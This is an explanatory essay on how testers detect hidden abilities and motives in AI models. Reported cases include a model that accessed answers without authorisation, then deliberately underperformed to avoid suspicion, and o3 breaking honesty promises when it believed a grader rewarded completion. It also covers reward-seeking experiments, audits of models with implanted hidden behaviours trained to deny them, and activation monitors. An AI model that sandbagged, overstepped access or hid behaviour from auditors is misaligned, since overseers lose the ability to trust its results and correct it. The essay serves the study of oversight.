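Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's published report on Claude Mythos in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Its reason was closer to that of the efficient firm that imitated an inefficient one than to that of the standard agent, who holds back because effort is unpleasant. Both the model and the firm held back because of what an observer would infer from a good result.

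One success at a task too hard to do by luck proves that a model has the ability. Failures are harder to interpret, but a very low score can also be evidence of ability. On a test of 100 questions with four answers each, random guessing should get about 25 right. The chance of getting 10 or fewer is about 1 in 7,300, so a model with that score can probably identify correct answers and is avoiding them. But a score of 25 would not distinguish a model that was deliberately underperforming from one that was guessing.

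The manager could separate ability from effort by raising the bonus until any technician would be diligent. A tester can do something similar if she knows what the model responds to, but a higher score alone doesn't show that the model was holding back before. In Su's experiment, success on the scheduling tasks rose from 60% to 100% under a scheme that gave the more valuable tasks to a larger model with a longer time to think, and allowed a second attempt after a failure. That is more like hiring a better technician and letting him come back to fix his mistakes, which doesn't reveal whether the old technician was trying.

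A tester could also train the model to answer some of the questions correctly, then see how well it does on the rest. If the other questions depend on unrelated facts, the training can't have supplied the answers, so a sharp improvement means the model already had them. This doesn't prove it had been holding back, because it may have misunderstood what the tester wanted. The method is less conclusive for skills such as programming, where practice on one problem can teach a model how to solve another. The tester then has to judge whether the model improved too quickly to have learned the skill from scratch.

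Training that rewards success without showing the model how to succeed can also fail to reveal a hidden ability, because a model that withholds the ability on every attempt never produces a success to reward. Training on examples of correct answers avoids this problem, but the tester has to be able to supply them. If she can't, a persistently low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability.

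### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A tester can also change what a model expects a grader to reward. Højmark and colleagues do this to study *reward-seeking*, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the developers.

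They could have described the grader's preferences in a prompt, but the model might have disbelieved the description or, like GPT-5.5, recognised a test. They instead changed its beliefs by training it further on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos:

1. One set of documents describes a world in which the grader rewards one kind of behaviour and another authority, such as the developer's leaders, prefers the opposite. A second set swaps the two preferences.
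2. The researchers train one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe only what the authorities want, so that the model can't simply copy an account of how AI systems behave.
3. Both copies then attempt the same tasks. If their behaviour differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preferences, the model sides with the grader.

The documents need to say that the two authorities disagree, because otherwise a model may infer what one wants from what the other wants. In an early experiment, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leaders, then gave it documents stating that European law required a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leaders must support the law and adopted the style.

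The method was tested on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights. One was trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version followed.

They then studied o3, an earlier OpenAI model, at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, o3 had to either keep an explicit promise to be honest or break it to complete a programming task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

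| Stage of training | Grader rewards completion, leaders prefer honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders prefer completion |
|---|---|---|
| **Early** | 40% | 24% |
| **Late** | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion about doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early stage and multiplied them by about 68 at the late stage. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so inability can't explain its frequent broken promises when it believed the grader rewarded completion.

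The trend was similar, though uneven, in 14 programming evaluations, which measured harmless habits such as whether the model used single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or leaders, but its choices changed much less when the documents described conflicts between other authorities. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests increased the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

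The results don't describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released, and they may not apply outside programming and the other tasks studied. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that some accidental difference made the documents about graders more influential. Such a difference would explain the trend during training less convincingly, unless later versions of o3 absorbed those documents more easily.

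The experiment works because it makes following the grader and following the developers lead to different behaviour. Some hypotheses remain observationally equivalent. A model would follow the grader whether it treated the grader's approval as an end in itself or sought approval to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding changes to its training. The researchers deliberately use a measure that doesn't distinguish between these motives.

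### Evidence from inside a model

If two models always give the same answers on a test, a tester might still tell them apart from their *activations*, the numbers they compute between receiving an input and producing an output. Santos-Grueiro points out that this can work if the two hypotheses predict different distributions of activations. For the same reason, an extra signal can help a manager whose technicians have identical records.

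Some of the evidence already comes from activations. Højmark and colleagues report that an activation monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Researchers also found an internal representation of the grader in another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. When they suppressed it, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, which suggests that the representation influenced what the model did.

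In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked such findings with other methods.

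To measure how well auditing methods work, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 such models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. They implanted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

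An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an audit as successful if any guess was right. They compared investigators that could only chat with the model with others that also had extra tools. One tool, which Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal something it has learned to conceal. Another forces the model to begin its reply with particular words.

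| What the investigator could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| **Ordinary chat only** | 35.5% |
| **Chat, plus text for the model to continue** | 58.0% |
| **Chat, plus requests for the user's next message** | 53.2% |
| **Chat, plus forced openings** | 51.6% |
| **Chat, plus changes to activations meant to make it honest** | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools need no access to activations, but they did no better than ordinary chat unless another model wrote a varied set of prompts for the investigator. Tools that use activations helped with some of the easier models. Among models that learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. These tools made little difference for models trained on example conversations.

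In theory, an extra signal can't hurt a principal who uses it correctly, because she can always ignore it. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that the AI investigator sometimes did worse with more tools. It could neglect a useful tool, mistake noise for evidence, or fail to turn good evidence into the right guess.

These success rates may not carry over to a model that behaves well only when tested. The training taught the models to deny their behaviour, but not to stop it during an audit. Some used flattery or self-promotion in ordinary replies. On a different benchmark, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that investigators who could read descriptions of a misaligned model's activations did better than those using other methods, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

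Such tools may become more important as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to focus on fully explaining how neural networks work, but now prioritizes research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

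Some researchers are more hopeful about explaining models more fully. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. In October 2026, using newer AI tools, he estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that this will explain models completely, because a neuron that recognises pointed objects might also contribute to a dangerous plan when it fires together with another neuron.
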